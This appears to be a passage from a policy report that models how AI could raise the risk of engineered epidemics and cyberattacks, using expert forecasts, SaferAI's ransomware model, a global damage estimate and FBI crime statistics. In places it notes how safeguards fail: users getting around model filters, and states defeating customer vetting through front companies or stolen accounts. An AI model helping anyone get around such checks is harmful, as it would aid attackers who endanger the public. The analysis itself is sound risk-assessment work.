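| Novices who complete the core tasks with AI | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The risk roughly doubles with five times as many successful novices and roughly quadruples with ten times as many. The points lie close to a straight line that starts at a yearly risk of about 0.2%, so this less-than-proportional growth need not indicate saturation. Each extra percentage point of novices who succeed adds about 0.02 percentage points of yearly risk. This fits the proportional model with a fixed amount of risk added for states, trained scientists and accidents.

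The earlier survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.25% gives about the same slope. In Righetti's model, the slope is about 0.03 if only the graduates' laboratory success changes, and roughly three times that in his full AI scenario, where other people also become more capable and more willing. The forecasters may simply have answered in proportion to the numbers in the question, so the straight line is better evidence of their beliefs than of how risk actually scales.

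### How much safeguards might help

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and then to add two protections. AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and prevent users from getting around their safeguards, and major economies would require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that these measures lowered the median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, so the experts expected them to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

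Righetti's estimates assume no new safeguards, but his model can also be used to estimate the effect of partial ones. If screening halved the practical success rate of everyone without a PhD, the yearly chance in the AI scenario would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%. Even if a measure stopped everyone without a PhD, the chance would still be 0.24%, because AI would also have made people with PhDs more successful.

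The experts' 0.4% forecast depends on conditions that don't hold at the end of 2026. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, and safeguards did little to keep sensitive information from novices in the computer-based biology study. The forecast also assumes that model safeguards and screening work together, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone. Screening would still apply to people who use downloaded models, because suppliers carry it out.

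## Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks

There is no record of engineered epidemics against which to check Righetti's estimates. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen every day, and police and security firms count many of them, so modellers can base some of the four factors on data and notice when a result is far off. But nearly all of these attacks are small, so the data's usefulness for estimating catastrophic risk depends on whether small and enormous attacks have the same causes.

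### Ransomware against small firms

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 SaferAI study, covers nine kinds of attack, ranging from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a government agency stealing weapons designs. For each, the researchers estimated the yearly damage without AI, then asked how AI would change each factor in that estimate.

Their published example is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals steal and lock a company's files and demand payment. They estimate that, without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives total losses of about $102 million a year.

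The success probability is itself the product of the probabilities of nine steps that could fail, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. Attackers have a 60% chance of getting into the network and a 50% chance of running their software there, and the other seven steps have chances of 65% to 90%. Although each step has at least a 50% chance of working, all nine work in only about one in 16 attempts.

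Attempts are much harder to count than successes. One industry source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people in the ransomware business. The source probably counted every scan and email. The researchers had no reliable count of failures, so they worked partly backward, dividing the known number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate is lower, the number of attempts must be higher. As with unnoticed terrorist attempts, we can estimate N × a × s from the record much better than a or s alone.

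The model passes one rough check. Scaled to all 3,000 people, it implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments, and the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The check isn't fully independent because several inputs came from similar industry reports, but no comparable check exists for biological models.

### Human and simulated experts

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers took tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor, assuming that an AI system could solve a given task and everything easier. Nine of the 43 experts they invited took part, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

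The nine experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which took 50 estimates per person in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

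The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, and the gap widened as the assumed AI improved. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no such limit. But the experts also disagreed about what keeps people from becoming ransomware attackers. Some thought the main barriers weren't technical, because ransomware suppliers may demand a deposit from new partners and a gang needs a reputation that victims take seriously. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, freely available code. AI that makes hacking easy would add many more attackers if the second view is right than if the first is.

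The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across all the experts. For small-firm ransomware, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts gave a most likely total of $103 million a year with 2025 AI, and a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve every task in both tests, the most likely total was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

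### Which factor did the work

Among the seven scenarios in which the AI of the time raised total risk, risk rose most for phishing by amateurs, where AI can write personalized emails and research targets.

To divide the change in risk among the four factors, the researchers used logarithms. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attempts per attacker by 25%, raises the success rate by 60% and leaves damage per success unchanged. Risk then rises fourfold. In dollars, each factor's contribution depends on the order of counting. Starting from $100 million, doubling the attackers adds $100 million if it comes first and $200 million if it comes last. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters:

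| Factor | Multiplied by | Natural logarithm | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.25 | 0.22 | 16% |
| Success probability | 1.6 | 0.47 | 34% |
| Damage per success | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 4 | 1.39 | 100% |

In this example, risk quadruples while the number of attackers doubles. Someone who plotted risk against the number of attackers would conclude that risk grows with the square of that number, although no attacker affects any other.

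No factor dominated across the SaferAI study's nine scenarios by this method, and attempts per attacker was never the largest driver in any of them. The simulated experts' reasons were that more attempts attract more police attention and need more infrastructure, which AI doesn't provide. These results are shares of the change in risk, so they don't measure how much risk rose. For example, a factor with a 50% share has doubled if risk rose fourfold, but has grown by only about 5% if risk rose by 10%.

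In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that 2025's AI would get in skilled attackers' way and sometimes mislead them. The fall is also partly an artifact of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the study calculates an average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely number of groups is 10, with a range of 1 to 40 and an average of 13.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 11, with a narrower range of 9 to 13. The average is now 11, so the modelled number of groups falls by 19% even though the expert expected a rise. If the same thing happened to all four factors, estimated risk would drop by more than half.

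The results also describe outdated AI. The best model in the study solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that its developer ran. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. Progress of this kind may matter most for the hardest targets. The simulated experts' estimates for sabotage of a large electricity company consistently followed the pattern of a threshold model: 2025's AI couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks, but an AI able to solve all the test tasks probably could.

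### A calculation for the whole world

Anterola and colleagues combine the number of actors and their attempts into one factor, volume, and multiply it by the success probability and the harm per success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide this among ten kinds of attack. For example, they assume 80 million password-stealing attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion.

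They then suppose that anyone can use an AI model with the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview. They assume that this adds 20% more password-stealing attempts and that 12% of the added attempts succeed, which costs another $19.2 billion. Repeating the calculation for every kind of attack gives the $67.9 billion total:

| Type of attack | Yearly damage without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill phishing and malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
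| Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organizations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

The authors chose these values themselves to illustrate the method and fitted the first column to add up to $500 billion. The table is therefore useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

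These estimates assume that AI improves only the added attempts and that existing attackers succeed as often as before. If existing attackers also used AI and reached the same success rates, the first three rows would add about $164 billion instead of $68 billion. On these numbers, giving existing attackers better tools adds more damage than new attackers do.

The model's measured skill has little effect on the estimated total. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten tries, and the method uses that 60% as the success rate for attacks on large firms. With a model that never completed the test, the method would still give $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from assumptions about simpler crimes.

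The last row is tiny because of the assumptions that AI mostly draws less skilled people into such attacks and that at least 99.8% of their attempts fail. If AI instead doubled the success rate of the states and groups already attempting them, that row would add $30 billion. The baseline for these attacks may also be too high, since it implies about six $3 billion infrastructure attacks and slightly more than one $10 billion national-scale attack a year. NotPetya, the 2017 attack that many call the costliest ever, did about $10 billion in damage.

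### Open and restricted release

To compare ways of releasing a model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added damage by an exposure scalar. It equals 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, and it is higher or lower for other kinds of release:

| Release | Scalar for the least skilled attackers | Scalar for the most capable states | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
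| Anyone can download the model | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

The scalars are also guesses. The third row implies that filters hold back governments more than amateurs, which seems backwards. The fourth row is more plausible. Checking customers' identities cuts the exposure to amateurs a thousandfold but exposure to states only elevenfold, because a state can set up a front company or steal an account. These checks would therefore prevent most of the added damage but do much less to stop the attackers who could cause a catastrophe. They also work only until a comparable model is released for download, which now happens within months.

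The same method produced no figure for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues found that nobody has observed the volume, success rate or harm of sophisticated modern attacks, so a wrong estimate can't be corrected by comparing it with real outcomes. They also found no AI test that covers a whole attack, still has room for higher scores, and has been checked by several organizations. Righetti filled the same gaps with explicit guesses. The two papers don't contradict each other, since he was estimating the risk and they were looking for a threshold that an auditor could verify.

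### What the counts show

The FBI collects reports of online crime from the public. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the complaint totals for two years, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the 2025 losses, and Anterola and colleagues give the 2024 losses.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
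| Reported losses | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Loss per complaint | $19,300 | $20,700 | +7% |

By the logarithmic method, about 70% of the growth in losses came from more complaints and 30% from larger losses per complaint. The complaint data don't show the success rate, because most people don't report failed attempts. More complaints could therefore mean more attempts, a higher success rate or more willingness to report.

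About 85% of the losses came from fraud, in which criminals deceive a person into paying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports over $3 billion in losses from business email fraud alone. The totals therefore test the models' estimates for phishing and fraud much better than their estimates for espionage or sabotage.

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately, and it recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes how scammers use AI to create fake profiles, identity documents and copies of people's voices. AI-related complaints made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Even if none of them would have happened without AI, and there had been none in 2024, they would explain at most 15% of the rise in complaints and 21% of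 the rise in losses.

Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and the FBI acknowledges that its figures for AI-related crime may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, twice the average for other complaints. But investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and they may cause large losses whether or not the criminal uses AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a given scam more profitable.

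Reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $148.2 billion for 2025, up 25.8% from 2024. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's figures, which rose by the same percentage, so its growth rate doesn't independently confirm the increase.

The $500 billion global figure comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of victims with data on security spending. Their 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defense but excludes stolen intellectual property. An extra $67.9 billion a year would be well within that uncertainty, so no one could tell from the total whether AI is already causing that much damage or almost none.

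From 2023 to 2024, the number of active ransomware groups rose by 40%, from 68 to 95, while total ransom payments fell by 36%, according to industry figures cited in the SaferAI study. Payments per group therefore fell by more than half. This may be partly because police broke up large gangs and their members regrouped in smaller ones, which increased the number of groups but not the number of people. Victims had also become less willing to pay. A forecast that scaled payments with the number of groups would have been badly wrong.

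Volume has therefore probably risen, damage per complaint has barely changed after adjusting for inflation, and any change in the success rate is unknown. None of these figures covers 2026, when much stronger models arrived and Google's monthly count of newly exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds.

### From small attacks to catastrophes

If the sizes of cyberattacks follow a power law, as the death tolls of terrorist attacks roughly do, researchers could use frequent small attacks to estimate how often enormous ones will happen. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks a year that each cost at least $1 million. Attacks that cost at least $10 billion would then happen about once a year if the exponent is 2, but about once a century if it is 2.5. A small error in the exponent matters this much because the estimate extrapolates across four powers of ten.

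The exponent could also change, since AI may not help with small and large attacks equally. If AI raised the chance of passing each step from 50% to 60%, a simple attack with three steps would become 1.7 times as likely to succeed, while a difficult one with 12 steps would become nine times as likely. Ordinary crime could then rise modestly while the risk of a catastrophe rose much more steeply. But if the difficult attack contains one step that AI can't help with and that almost always fails, small attacks could multiply while the large one stayed nearly impossible.

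Motive is another difference. Most cybercriminals want money, and the human experts in the SaferAI study pointed out that ransomware gangs set demands a victim can afford, because a larger demand may bankrupt the company. The states in the study's sabotage scenarios also hold back, aiming for serious damage that doesn't provoke full retaliation. Both kinds of attacker keep H below what they could achieve, so data on their attacks can't show what someone without that restraint would do with the same tools.

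The study acknowledges part of this problem. It asked experts for a likely value and a range for each factor, but says people are poor at including rare disasters in such answers. It suggests modeling extreme cases separately and giving decision-makers both the average damage and the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount.

Separate modeling would still need a starting point for people who have never attempted an attack. The paper's example is amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The number of such attackers and their attempt rate are both currently assumed to be zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. A model built on the crime record can estimate how much more dangerous existing attackers become, but modelers have to guess how many newly capable people will try, as Righetti did for biology.
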